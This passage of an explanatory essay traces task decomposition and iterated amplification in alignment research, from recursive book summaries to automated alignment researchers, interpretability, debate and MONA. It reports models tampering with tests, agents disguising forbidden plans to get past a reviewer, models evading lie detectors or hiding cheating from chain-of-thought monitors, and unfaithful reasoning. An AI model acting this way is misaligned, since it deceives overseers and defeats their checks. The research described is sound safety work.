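To test the result, two workers read each of 40 popular books from 2020, wrote their own summaries, and rated the other summaries from 1 to 7. Over 5% of the best model's summaries got a 6 and over 15% got a 5. Some human summaries got those scores too, but the model's summaries were much worse on average.

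The whole-book summaries also scored lower than the summaries at any single step, because errors accumulated from step to step. The process reduced a novel of about 120,000 tokens to a summary of at most 384. If an important detail had an 80% chance of surviving each of the four rounds, it would reach the final summary only 41% of the time.

Other losses came from where the program cut the text. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand. The rest of the chapter shows that he wants a dance, but the model was given only the passage and reported a marriage proposal. Chapter summaries can also leave out a clue in a mystery that looks trivial until the last chapter, or details that gradually build resentment between two characters but are each too small to include. The finished summaries often read like lists of events.

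Training on more of the tree didn't help. A model trained only on the first group of passages and the step that combined them did about as well on whole books as one trained at every level. The last model trained on the full tree was noticeably worse than the one before it. The researchers couldn't explain this and said it might be a bug or chance. But they found that workers agreed less about which summary was better when the summaries they worked from were less coherent, which is a direct problem for amplification because it relies on such judgments.

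The project is good evidence that splitting a task can make human feedback practical. Its results mostly suggest that quality does not hold up as the tree gets deeper, but they come from one rule for dividing books and a model that could read only a few pages at once.

### Supervising the steps

As these models improved, Ought restated the case for decomposition in a 2022 post. The post distinguished process-based systems, built from steps that people can understand and supervise directly, from outcome-based systems, which developers train as a whole by supervising their final results. Most systems are somewhere in between.

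Ought gave two reasons to prefer supervising the process. In the short term, this would make AI useful for work whose outcomes come too late to train on, such as long-range forecasting, policy decisions and theoretical research. In the long term, it would avoid catastrophes caused by systems that learn to game the measure of success, because training that doesn't reward the final score gives a model less incentive to find tricks that raise it. Ought said that almost none of this was new and credited most of the new part to Christiano and Jonathan Uesato, a machine learning researcher.

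A reader of the post objected that human supervision is scarce and might be better used to specify the outcome more carefully than to design and improve complicated processes.

In *Iterated Decomposition*, Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023) applied Ought's approach to Elicit, its research assistant. A developer started with a simple decomposition of a task, ran it on papers for which people had already worked out the answers, looked for the step that had failed, and refined it. The researchers built a tool that displays every call to the language model, so the developer could see where an answer went wrong.

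| Task | Accuracy with the simple method | Accuracy after refinement | Test items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the medical trial use a placebo? | 71% | 98% | 48 |
| What was the placebo? | 25% | 65% | 20 |
| How well did participants stick to the treatment? | 53% | 70% | 135 |
| Questions about language-processing papers | 38% | 69% | 100 |

These are large gains, but most of them came from reading more of the paper. The simple method answered from a single paragraph, and often picked the wrong one. For the first placebo question, the researchers split the task to follow their own reasoning, so the model listed the groups in the trial and checked whether any had received a placebo. They also had the model answer the question for every paragraph separately and combine the answers. Nearly all the improvement came from using every paragraph. A simple search for words such as "placebo" and "open-label"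 scored 94% on that question, but only 10% on describing the placebo.

The developers also had the correct answers throughout and used them to decide which steps needed work. The study therefore shows that readable steps make a system easier to repair when somebody knows the right answer. It doesn't test whether they help with the forecasting and policy questions where Ought most wanted to supervise the process.

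Reppert and colleagues thought process supervision was ahead because language models were still weak and complex tasks needed several calls. They expected that, without better infrastructure, outcome-based training would "eventually crush process supervision performance-wise". Their list of remaining work included distillation and other ways of making decomposition efficient enough to compete.

### Whether the written steps matter

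Supervising a model's reasoning is useful only if the reasoning determines the answer. Earlier work had found that when language models were asked to think step by step, their answers often stayed the same even if researchers cut the chain of thought short or put mistakes in it. Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, tested whether splitting questions into subquestions would make the answers depend more on the reasoning.

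The researchers, nearly all at the AI company Anthropic, compared three methods on 1,200 multiple-choice questions. With an ordinary chain of thought, the model reasoned freely. In chain-of-thought decomposition, it wrote subquestions and answered them in turn in the same context. In factored decomposition, it answered each subquestion in a fresh context that left out the original question, then used the results to answer the original question. The model chose the subquestions itself, guided by 14 worked examples.

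| | Chain of thought | Chain-of-thought decomposition | Factored decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| How often a mistake inserted in the reasoning changed the answer | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Change in accuracy when the prompt contained a misleading hint, in points | −11.3 | −16.0 | −3.6 |

Factored decomposition lost 4.2 points of accuracy, or about 50 extra wrong answers in 1,200, but its answers depended much more on the written steps and misleading hints affected them less. If the user suggests a wrong answer, for example, a copy that sees only a subquestion never reads the suggestion. This is a small version of what Christiano wanted from low-bandwidth oversight. When the question was split within one context, misleading hints did more harm than they did with ordinary chain of thought.

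The higher sensitivity to mistakes is also a drawback, because a wrong subanswer is more likely to spoil an answer that depends on it, as in the card puzzle. The test used questions the model could often answer without decomposition, and it got 72.8% right with no examples and no written reasoning. The test shows that separate contexts make the written steps a better guide to how the model reached its answer, but not that the steps are good.

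### Rewarding the result

Reasoning models largely confirmed the prediction about performance. Their developers could let a model try a problem many times and reinforce whatever led to a correct result, without deciding how to split the problem or what a good step looks like. Reppert and colleagues had already noted that Uesato and others got better reasoning on mathematical word problems by supervising the steps, but needed more human labels to do so.

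This weakened Ought's short-term argument more than its long-term one. Supervising steps was supposed to make AI useful for tasks where outcomes were unavailable, but models trained on checkable problems also became better at many other kinds of reasoning. Developers still can't check a thirty-year forecast, so the gap Ought described remains, but process-based systems no longer have an obvious lead on such tasks.

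The worry about gaming became more concrete when some models rewarded for passing tests learned to tamper with the tests. Reasoning models also write out their steps, which people can inspect. But the training rewards the result, so it doesn't ensure that the steps accurately describe how the model reached it. The 2023 results on ordinary chain of thought are a reason to be careful about assuming that they do.

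### A million moves without a mistake

Decomposition came back as a way to do longer tasks. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Earlier research had found that leading models usually failed beyond five or six disks when they had to write out all the moves themselves.

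The researchers gave each move to a separate call of a small language model, which saw the position of the disks, the previous move and the strategy. It replied with the next move and the resulting position, which the program passed to the next call. For every move, the program collected several replies and accepted the first one to get k votes ahead of any other. If each reply is right with probability p, and all the wrong replies agree with one another, the chance of getting all s moves right is

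(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)⁻ˢ

If a model makes one error in a thousand replies, a single call per move has essentially no chance of completing a million moves without a mistake. Requiring a two-vote lead for each move raises the chance to about 35%, and requiring a three-vote lead raises it to about 99.9%. The researchers used a three-vote lead, and the system completed the puzzle without a mistake.

In this analysis, if each worker makes one move, the expected cost of a task with s moves grows as s × ln s, only slightly faster than the number of moves. If each worker makes several, the cost grows exponentially with the number of moves per worker, because two workers rarely agree on a long sequence unless both get all of it right.

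Like Christiano's reliability amplification, the method relies on errors being independent. The researchers checked this by running the model twice on 10,000 random moves, and it never got the same move wrong both times. Some errors in the full run were shared, though, and one move took 18 rounds to settle. The program reduced the number of shared errors by discarding replies that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, since these were more likely to be wrong.

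The result is strong evidence that many small, unreliable agents can carry out a known plan, but not that they can find one. The researchers chose the steps and wrote the strategy into every prompt, much as the 2018 program contained a rule for every puzzle. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short ordinary program could solve the Towers of Hanoi. They leave planning to future work, but report promising early results from agents that split large multiplications recursively and vote on the splits.

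Unlike most recent work of this kind, the paper claims a benefit for safety. It argues that workers with one narrow job would be easier to confine and audit, would find it harder to collude, and could be small models, which are less dangerous. The researchers didn't test these claims. Yudkowsky's objection to Christiano applies here too, because a worker that moves one disk can't tell what the whole process is for. Whether the process does harm depends on whoever wrote the strategy.

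### Models that divide their own work

In a recursive language model, the model decides how to split the task. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab designed the method in *Recursive Language Models* (2025) for inputs too long for a model to read. The program stores the input as a variable in a Python session and shows the model only its length and opening. The model writes code to search the text, split it and call other models on the pieces. It stores their replies in more variables, looks at short extracts, and writes more code until it has an answer.

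Having a language model decompose a task by writing code is close to strong HCH, in which a person could sort a million items by passing labels for them without reading the whole list. A loop can send out thousands of subquestions, which would take far too long to write one at a time.

Zhang and colleagues tested different depths of recursion with GPT-5, using the cheaper GPT-5-mini for the calls. The scores are out of 100:

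| Task | GPT-5 alone | Code, but no calls to other models | One level of calls | Three levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a large body of code | 24 | 58 | 62 | 58 |
| Research questions across 1,000 documents | 0 | 88 | 91.3 | 92 |
| Questions that depend on nearly every line | 44 | 36 | 56 | 58 |
| Questions that depend on nearly every pair of lines | 0.1 | 43.9 | 58 | 76 |

On the code and document tasks, most of the gain came from letting the model write code to search the input. GPT-5 alone scored zero on the documents because they didn't fit in its context. Recursion clearly helped when the answer depended on almost everything in the input, and the third level added much only on the pairs of lines. One level of calls cost an average of $0.11 to $0.99 per task, compared with $0.13 to $0.16 for GPT-5 alone on the tasks it could attempt.

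Depth helped less with Qwen3-Coder, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, which scored 66 on the questions about code without any calls and 44 with three levels. It often wrote code that failed to run, and at greater depth the models it called made the same mistakes. Wang (2026), in *Think, But Don't Overthink*, repeated the experiment with two other open models. One level of calls improved accuracy on complex reasoning, but a second level reduced it. Using the method for simple searches also reduced accuracy. In one comparison, the running time rose from 3.6 seconds to 344.5 seconds.

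The most relevant test for problem factorisation used long reasoning problems made of interlocking parts. GPT-5.2 alone solved 26% of the mathematics problems. When it could call other models and had to choose its own split, it solved 5.6%, and with the researchers' hints about how to decompose the problems, it solved 32%. The corresponding scores in computer science were 40.4%, 11% and 46%. In chess, the model's own approach raised its score from 36.6% to 93% without hints. A capable model can therefore choose a split that works much worse than not splitting the problem at all, though in mathematics and computer science human advice on where to divide the problem raised scores above those of the model working alone.

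Zhang and colleagues also trained a small model on 1,000 examples of a larger one working recursively, which taught it to build a better tree and improved its scores by a median of 28%. Distillation in iterated amplification did almost the reverse, training X to answer without the tree. In another experiment, the researchers used only rewards that a program could check to train a small model to work recursively, so outcome-based training can produce recursion.

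*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes a model that opens a separate context for a subproblem, solves it there, and returns only the answer. This is the structure of weak HCH, except that no person's judgment defines a good way to split the problem or combine the answers.

Zhang and colleagues present recursion as a way to handle long inputs and long reasoning. They don't claim that it keeps a system faithful to what people want, and they say that guardrails for these systems are still "highly underexplored". Christiano's argument for safety depended on every node in the tree acting as a well-meaning person would, but each node in these systems does whatever its training has made it likely to do.

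### One worker for sixteen hours

Ought had wanted to split tasks into small pieces partly because long examples of human work are hard to collect. With reinforcement learning on results, developers can train a model on long tasks without such examples.

METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, estimates the task length at which a model fails half the time. Length here means the time a skilled person would need, not the time the model runs. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, updated in May 2026, METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure anything longer. METR also published a measurement of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, but didn't consider it robust.

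Sixteen hours is 96 ten-minute turns in Ought's relay, whose players rarely had time to understand the whole program. A single model that works through the task can remember why it wrote a line of code. It can also notice that the easiest way to fix one part is to change another, which a hundred workers with ten minutes each probably wouldn't.

Decomposition is still useful for long tasks. A model's performance tends to decline as its context fills up, which is why Zhang and colleagues wanted to keep most of the input out of it. Coding assistants already hand parts of their work to other copies. But the model can now keep track of the overall problem and delegate only what is convenient. The strict version of Ought's hypothesis, in which nobody sees the whole problem, gives up that advantage for the sake of supervision.

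That trade is still worth considering for tasks where supervision is the main difficulty. METR, whose tasks mostly involve software, can estimate these horizons because it can tell whether a model completed each task. No comparable figure exists for planning a transit system, because nobody could say which plans had succeeded.

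## Where alignment research went instead

By the time a single model could work through a sixteen-hour task, most of the people who had developed iterated amplification had moved on to other work. Christiano, who wrote the 2018 paper on the five puzzles with Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei, later founded the Alignment Research Center, where he looks for formal explanations of neural networks. Shlegeris runs Redwood Research, a non-profit best known for AI control, the study of how to get useful work from a model that may be trying to subvert its developers. Amodei heads Anthropic and published the essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* in 2025.

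Other people in this history moved too:

| Person | Earlier work | Later work |
|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Irving | Proposed debate with Christiano and Amodei | Debate theory at the UK's AI Security Institute |
| Beth Barnes | Ran the debates about physics problems | Founded METR |
| Evan Hubinger | Analysed HCH and drew up versions of iterated amplification | Leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests alignment methods |
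| Andreas Stuhlmüller | Led Ought's experiments with people | Runs Elicit |

Irving stayed closest to the original idea. Elicit became a separate company in 2023. Researchers use it to find and summarise scientific papers, which is useful work but much easier to check than a transit plan.

### OpenAI's change of plan

OpenAI, where Christiano had tested iterated amplification on puzzles, published a new alignment plan in August 2022. It would train models on human ratings, build other models to help people give those ratings, and eventually train models to do alignment research. The second step carried on Christiano's idea, and OpenAI gave its recursive book summaries as an example. But it expected the eventual solution to come from the models doing alignment research. OpenAI said that nobody knew of an alignment method that would keep working at every level of ability, so the practical course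 was to build a system good enough at research to find better methods.

The plan assumed that people can judge alignment research much more easily than they can do it. Ought had made a similar assumption when it switched from splitting up tasks to splitting up the checking of answers. If the assumption is wrong, an automated researcher will learn to write reports that look convincing, which is the same problem as with an AI that plans transit systems.

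In July 2023 OpenAI created a team called Superalignment to carry out the plan, led by Jan Leike and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. The company promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then and gave it four years to solve the main technical problems. The team was to build an automated alignment researcher about as good as a human one and then run it on a huge scale. Its programme included scalable oversight, interpretability, and deliberately training misaligned models to see whether its tests would detect them.

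OpenAI's Superalignment team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike said his team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power, and he joined Anthropic to continue similar work. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) found no named successor to Superalignment and no public alignment agenda at OpenAI. The team broke up over priorities and resources early in its planned four years, so none of this is evidence against the research itself.

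### Counting the field

Arb Research also sorted about 800 links into roughly 70 research agendas and, for most agendas, guessed how many people worked on them full time. Neither iterated amplification nor HCH is among these agendas or on the survey's short list of agendas known to be inactive, so the method had apparently faded too long before 2025 to count as a recent loss.

| Agenda | Estimated full-time staff |
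|---|---|
| Iterative alignment (adjusting a model by training on its outputs) | Over 500 |
| Reverse engineering a model's computations | 100–200 |
| Sparse coding (splitting a model's internal activity into concepts) | 50–100 |
| Monitoring a model's written reasoning | 10–100 |
| Extracting latent knowledge | 20–40 |
| AI control | 5–50 |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | 2–20 |
| Using AIs to supervise stronger AIs | 1–10 |

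The fourteen entries under interpretability add up to roughly 400 to 900 people. The four entries with estimates under "Make AI solve it", which covers debate, weak-to-strong generalisation and similar work, add up to 20 to 80. Debate has no estimate, and both totals count some people more than once, but double counting is unlikely to explain a tenfold difference.

Most of the alignment workforce has stayed with iterative alignment, the ordinary post-training that every large developer does, of which RLHF is the best-known kind. Christiano had wanted to improve on this kind of training because it relies on people recognising good answers. Interpretability has the second-largest group of researchers, but a much smaller one.

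These figures are rough guesses. The team spent about two hours on each entry and says it isn't expert in most of them. After publication, a reader pointed out that one entry had attached invented titles to three real papers. The survey doesn't give a total for funding, although it lists a 2025 call in which Open Philanthropy offered $40 million across 21 areas.

Its yearly totals are also a poor measure of the field's growth. It had about 200 links in 2023, 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025, but *Methodology*, the project's notes on how it works, attributes the increase partly to a more thorough search and estimates that the field grows around 20% a year. At that rate, 200 links would have grown to fewer than 300 in two years.

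### Learning from a weaker teacher

In December 2023 the Superalignment team published its best-known result. Collin Burns and colleagues wanted to know what happens when the supervisor is less capable than the model, as people eventually will be. Nobody could test that directly, so they used a small model in place of the person:

1. They trained the small model on questions with correct answers.
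2. The small model labelled a new set of questions and got many of them wrong.
3. They trained a much larger model on those labels.
4. They compared it with a copy of the larger model that had trained on correct answers.

They then calculated how much of the possible improvement the larger model had achieved despite its poor teacher:

share recovered = (large model with weak labels − small model) / (large model with correct labels − small model)

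If the small model scores 60%, and the large one scores 90% when trained on correct labels and 75% when trained on the small model's labels, then training on the small model's labels recovers half of the gap between 60% and 90%.

The large models usually did better than their teachers. On language tasks, GPT-4 came close to GPT-3.5's performance with a teacher about as capable as GPT-2, once its training let it keep its own confident answers when the teacher's labels disagreed. The results were much weaker on the task closest to RLHF, predicting which of two chatbot replies a person would prefer, where the large models typically recovered about a tenth of the gap between their teachers' performance and what they could achieve when trained on correct labels.

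This approach addresses Christiano's translation problem. A pretrained model already knows the language, so the teacher doesn't need to know it. Someone who can judge only the simplest sentences labels those, and training has to make the model apply everything it knows to the rest. Nobody has to break questions into subquestions, and each label takes one judgment instead of ten calls to a model.

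ARC had described this weakness two years earlier. Labels on easy cases don't favour a truthful model over one that answers as its teacher would. Burns and colleagues hoped that the truth would usually be easier to learn, because the model already represents it. But they warned that their experiment might overstate how well the method works. A large model may have trouble copying a small model's errors, but it could easily copy human errors, because it was trained on billions of words written by people. The pretraining text also contains people's own answers to questions like those in the experiment, which it wouldn't for a task beyond human ability.

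"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" also tested a chain of models, in which a small model taught a slightly larger one, which then taught the next. This helped on chess puzzles. The chain looks like iterated amplification, but no person with helpers improves the labels at each step, so any improvement depends on what each model already knows.

Goel and colleagues found in 2025 that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. A weak model is a useful teacher partly because it makes different mistakes from its student, so this trend reduces the benefit, just as shared errors weaken voting among copies of Hugh.

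### Automated researchers

The plan to automate alignment research outlived the team OpenAI had set up for it. In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported a test of the plan at Anthropic in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten known problems, such as deception, each in a small open model that exhibited the problem.

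Five agents worked on a problem in parallel. Each one read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method, wrote it up before seeing any results, and had another model check the code for cheating. It then trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. A separate program scored the result on three to five public benchmarks, and the agent posted the score for the other agents to read. This continued for up to 48 hours.

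The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved. A model that started at 40% and reached 70% would have closed half of the gap to 100%. The program combined the benchmarks by their geometric mean, which is zero if any one of them is zero, so an agent couldn't succeed by improving on one and ignoring the others. These are the best results that Chen and colleagues reported:

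| Problem | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 96% |
| Deception | 82% |
| Prompt injection | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | 67% |
| Social bias | 60% |
| Privacy violation | 57% |
| Power seeking | 41% |
| Hallucination | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% |
| Sycophancy | 26% |

The agents' top method for each of the ten problems also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains mostly held up in longer conversations, in which another model invented scenarios to provoke the bad behaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

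The improvements came with lower scores on other tests. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions, but their samples were so small that a drop of about 11 points could go undetected. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The method that nearly eliminated reward hacking lowered the model's score on school mathematics by ten points.

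For comparison, 28 people with at least a year's experience in AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose a method. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven problems the people worked on, taking about six hours on average. But the people couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. More surprisingly, agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own.

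The set-up partly resembles Ought's relay, in that each agent started every attempt in a fresh session and relied on notes from earlier sessions. When the researchers removed the forum where the agents shared results, the score on sycophancy fell from 23.3% to 17.1%, although they ran each condition only once. Unlike Ought's players, every agent knew the whole problem and got a reliable score within the hour.

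About 2.4% of the 1,601 methods involved cheating. In most of these cases, an agent resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score, but some agents copied the format of the benchmarks or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. None of these methods became a reported result. Chen and colleagues point out that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined agent might tamper with the scoring.

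They also tried something closer to the situation that worried Christiano, in which a model helps train its stronger successor. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, from before most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours, it had used about 2,400 examples to raise the model's score on an automated audit of the ten problems to 65%, compared with 72% for the released version. The two models were almost equal in general ability, though, and the agent had used the same audit to improve its method.

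All of this depends on an objective benchmark, which showed which methods worked without the agents having to persuade anyone. Chen and colleagues contrast their ten problems with scalable oversight and eliciting latent knowledge, which have no such benchmark. They cite an argument by Bowkis and colleagues (2026) that automated researchers could be dangerous on tasks like those because people would miss their errors. Automated researchers can speed up work on alignment failures that somebody already knows how to measure. For other failures, people would need something like iterated amplification, or a replacement for it, before they could trust the automated researchers' work.

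### Looking inside the model

Iterated amplification tries to bring the overseer up to the model's level of knowledge, one answer at a time. Interpretability researchers instead look inside the model for what it knows, so nobody has to follow an argument for it. If a model that forecasts transit ridership has worked out that its forecast is too high, its internal activity should contain some trace of that, whatever it writes in its report.

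The simplest tool is a linear probe. Researchers take the list of numbers that represents the model's state at some point, multiply each by a weight, and add up the results. They choose the weights so that the total is high for one kind of text, such as requests with harmful intent, and low for others. But a probe can only find what researchers already have examples of.

A sparse autoencoder is meant to find the model's concepts without examples. It rewrites the model's state x as a sum

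x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

in which each d is a fixed direction that may correspond to a concept, each f is how strongly that concept is present, and b is a constant. Training makes the sum as close to x as possible, with a penalty that keeps nearly all the f values at zero. If it works, a state that looked like thousands of meaningless numbers becomes a short list of concepts that a person can read.

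In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported disappointing practical results from sparse autoencoders. The team had used the concepts they found to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request missing from the training examples, but ordinary linear probes did better with much less computation. The team gave sparse autoencoders lower priority. Its later work is what Arb Research calls pragmatic interpretability, which applies simple tools to specific safety problems instead of trying to reverse-engineer the whole model.

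That was one team and one kind of task, and other results in 2025 were more encouraging. Anthropic researchers traced the steps inside one of their models as it added two numbers. The model estimated the rough size of the answer and worked out the last digit separately, but when asked how it got the answer, it described carrying the one, as taught in school. Questioning the model would not have exposed the difference. However, the researchers said their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

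In another Anthropic experiment, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's parameters and training data succeeded. The fourth could only talk to the model, and failed. The successful teams used several methods, including sparse autoencoders and searches through the training data, so the result is stronger evidence for the value of access to parameters and training data than for any one kind of interpretability.

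None of these methods does what iterated amplification was designed to do. They may show that a model is hiding something, but training also requires a way to tell which of two honest transit plans is better. A probe might find the answer, but only if the model already represents it and researchers have solved the problem that ARC posed with its vault.

Developers could turn a probe into a training signal by rewarding the model when the probe finds no deception, but the model may then learn to deceive in ways the probe misses. In 2025, Chris Cundy and Adam Gleave trained models this way with a lie detector. Some models became honest and others learned to evade the detector, depending largely on the detector's accuracy and how far training let the model drift from its starting point.

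Using a detector only to reject bad models is safer than training against it. Suppose that half of all training runs produce a deceptive model, and that the detector catches 90% of these and never flags an honest one. Out of 1,000 runs, developers would discard 450 models and keep 550, about 9% of which (50 models) would be deceptive. This calculation fails once training optimises against the detector, because the runs then produce more of the deceptive models that it misses.

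Interpretability took over one of iterated amplification's missing parts more than it replaced the scheme. Christiano's informed oversight and Hubinger's versions of amplification both needed a way to inspect the model being trained. Research on that inspection has continued, but without the tree of assistants that was supposed to use its results.

Reasoning models write out their steps, which gave researchers an easier way to inspect them. At OpenAI, Baker and colleagues (2025) found that a weaker model reading those steps caught a stronger one cheating on programming tasks much more often than a monitor that saw only its actions. When they penalised the stronger model for suspicious reasoning, it kept cheating but stopped mentioning it. The same year, Anthropic researchers slipped hints into questions and looked at cases where the model had clearly used them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned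 the hint in only 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%.

### What the oversight teams kept

Google DeepMind still has a team for what it calls amplified oversight, and the team has a central role in the company's 2025 plan for the safety of advanced AI. The team aims for feedback as good as a person would give if they understood all the model's reasons for an answer. This is close to Christiano's requirement that the overseer should know whatever the model knows, but DeepMind's plan doesn't rely on achieving it. The plan also includes monitoring and access controls meant to limit the damage if a model is misaligned despite the oversight.

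An older approach related to iterated amplification is recursive reward modelling, which Leike and colleagues proposed at DeepMind in 2018. A person trains assistants on the smaller job of helping to evaluate work, then uses them to rate a more capable model. For a transit plan, one assistant might check the ridership forecast and another the construction costs. The recursion applies only to the evaluation, so the model that writes the plan can use any method. People don't need to find a good way to split up the planning, the kind of step Ought's participants had found so hard, but they still need to split up the evaluation.

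AI-written critiques need even less structure. In 2022 OpenAI trained a model to point out flaws in summaries, and people who read its critiques found about 50% more flaws than people who didn't. Using critiques this way is a single step of amplification with no subquestions, and the person can check each critique against the text.

Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic tested the step more directly in the same year. They gave people difficult multiple-choice questions and a chat with an unreliable language model. People using the model did substantially better than people without it, and better than the model alone. Christiano's scheme needs the person and the model together to do better than the model alone. But the experiment covered only one round, and nobody trained a new model on the improved answers to see whether the gain would repeat.

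Researchers have also tested weak judges with strong debaters. Khan and colleagues (2024) gave two models a story that the judge couldn't read and had them argue for different answers to a question about it. Model judges reached 76% accuracy and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% without help. The debaters could quote the story, so much of the benefit came from showing the judge relevant text. Kenton and colleagues at DeepMind tested a wider range of tasks that year and found that debate consistently beat consultancy, in which a single AI argues for a randomly assigned answer. On tasks where the judge had all the information, results were mixed when they compared debate with the judge answering alone.

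The closest thing to the original recursion is what Engels and colleagues (2025) call nested scalable oversight, in which a trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted supervisor of the next. They had models play four oversight games and rated them with Elo scores, the system used to rank chess players. When the model was rated 400 points above its supervisor, the supervisor succeeded about 52% of the time in debate but only 9% to 14% of the time in the other three games. A chess player rated 400 points below an opponent can expect about 9% of the points, so the rules did very little to help the weaker side except in debate.

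Approval-based training has done better. *MONA: Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval Can Mitigate Multi-step Reward Hacking* (Farquhar, Lindner, Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) addresses cheating that earns reward only after several steps. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with later rewards, while MONA gives the model only the immediate reward for each step plus an overseer's judgment of whether the step looks wise.

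In one experiment, a model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself, and its reward depended on whether the program passed the tests. Under ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were easy to pass, and its programs got worse while its reward went up. With MONA, the reward for the first step was only the overseer's approval of the tests, so writing weak tests no longer increased the model's reward. MONA is very close to the version of iterated amplification that Christiano usually had in mind, which also trains on immediate ratings.

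MONA worked without a tree in these experiments because the overseer could judge each step directly. However, the model can't learn a clever long-term plan whose early steps look pointless to the overseer. A better-informed overseer would recognise more of these plans, so this limitation again raises the question of how to inform the overseer.

Some researchers still propose recursive decomposition under other names. Florian Mai and colleagues (2025) outlined a way to train a very capable model to split hard tasks into parts that people can supervise. Their plan depends on the hypothesis that if the solutions to the parts are aligned, the solution to the whole will be too. Armstrong and Yudkowsky had objected to that step in 2018, and the outline doesn't include an experiment that answers them. Stuhlmüller also still argues for the approach, and Arb Research's list for 2025 includes his essay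 *Against RL: The Case for System 2 Learning*.

### Saving approval from amplification

Christiano's critics disagree about how much of his work to keep. Steven Byrnes, who studies how to make brain-like AI safe, never thought iterated amplification would produce a powerful system. In *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026), he tries to keep Christiano's idea of approval-directed agents without the training method.

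He takes the reasoning from Abram Demski, another alignment researcher. An agent that tries to get a high rating from a person will manipulate the person if it can. An agent that evaluates its plan by what the person would think of it now has no such incentive, because that judgment comes before any manipulation, and people generally don't approve of plans to brainwash them.

Byrnes sees two obstacles to human supervision of an AI. First, the AI may consider billions or trillions of plans, too many for a person to rate, so a trained substitute has to do the rating, and it may be wrong. Second, the AI may be considering an idea in physics that the supervisor has never heard of, in which case the supervisor's present opinion of it is worthless. Amplification was Christiano's answer to both, but Byrnes rejects it.

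Byrnes looks to human pride for an alternative. Suppose Alex admires Hugh, who values honesty. Alex would love to have Hugh's approval, but he doesn't want to win it by a trick, because the Hugh he imagines would be appalled while Alex was still planning it. Byrnes thinks an innate drive in the brain produces this effect, and that something like it might work in an AI. He offers human pride as evidence that approval can guide a powerful mind, but says he doesn't have a plan for building such a mind.

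One commenter objected that if Alex relies on imagined approval and his idea of Hugh drifts away from what is actually good, no feedback will correct it. Iterated amplification had at least proposed a source of feedback, since a real person answers new questions with the current model's help throughout training.

Another commenter doubted the case against amplification. He argued that a language model had probably solved an open research problem in mathematics by 2026, so it was hard to maintain that systems of this kind could never become very powerful. He thought the critics might have shown only that such a system wouldn't stay aligned as it grew more capable. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks that models trained on human text must stay near the human level. But developers had by then trained their best models extensively on problems with checkable answers, so the success of those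 models is weak evidence about a system that learns only from a person and copies of itself.

The commenter who raised the problem of drift had opened the discussion by asking whether the cleverest people choose mathematics over philosophy or long-term strategy because others can recognise good work there. If so, human society hasn't worked out how to supervise people who know more than their judges. Byrnes agreed that fields do better when quality is easy to judge, but thought people like John von Neumann and Terence Tao mostly did mathematics because they enjoyed it.
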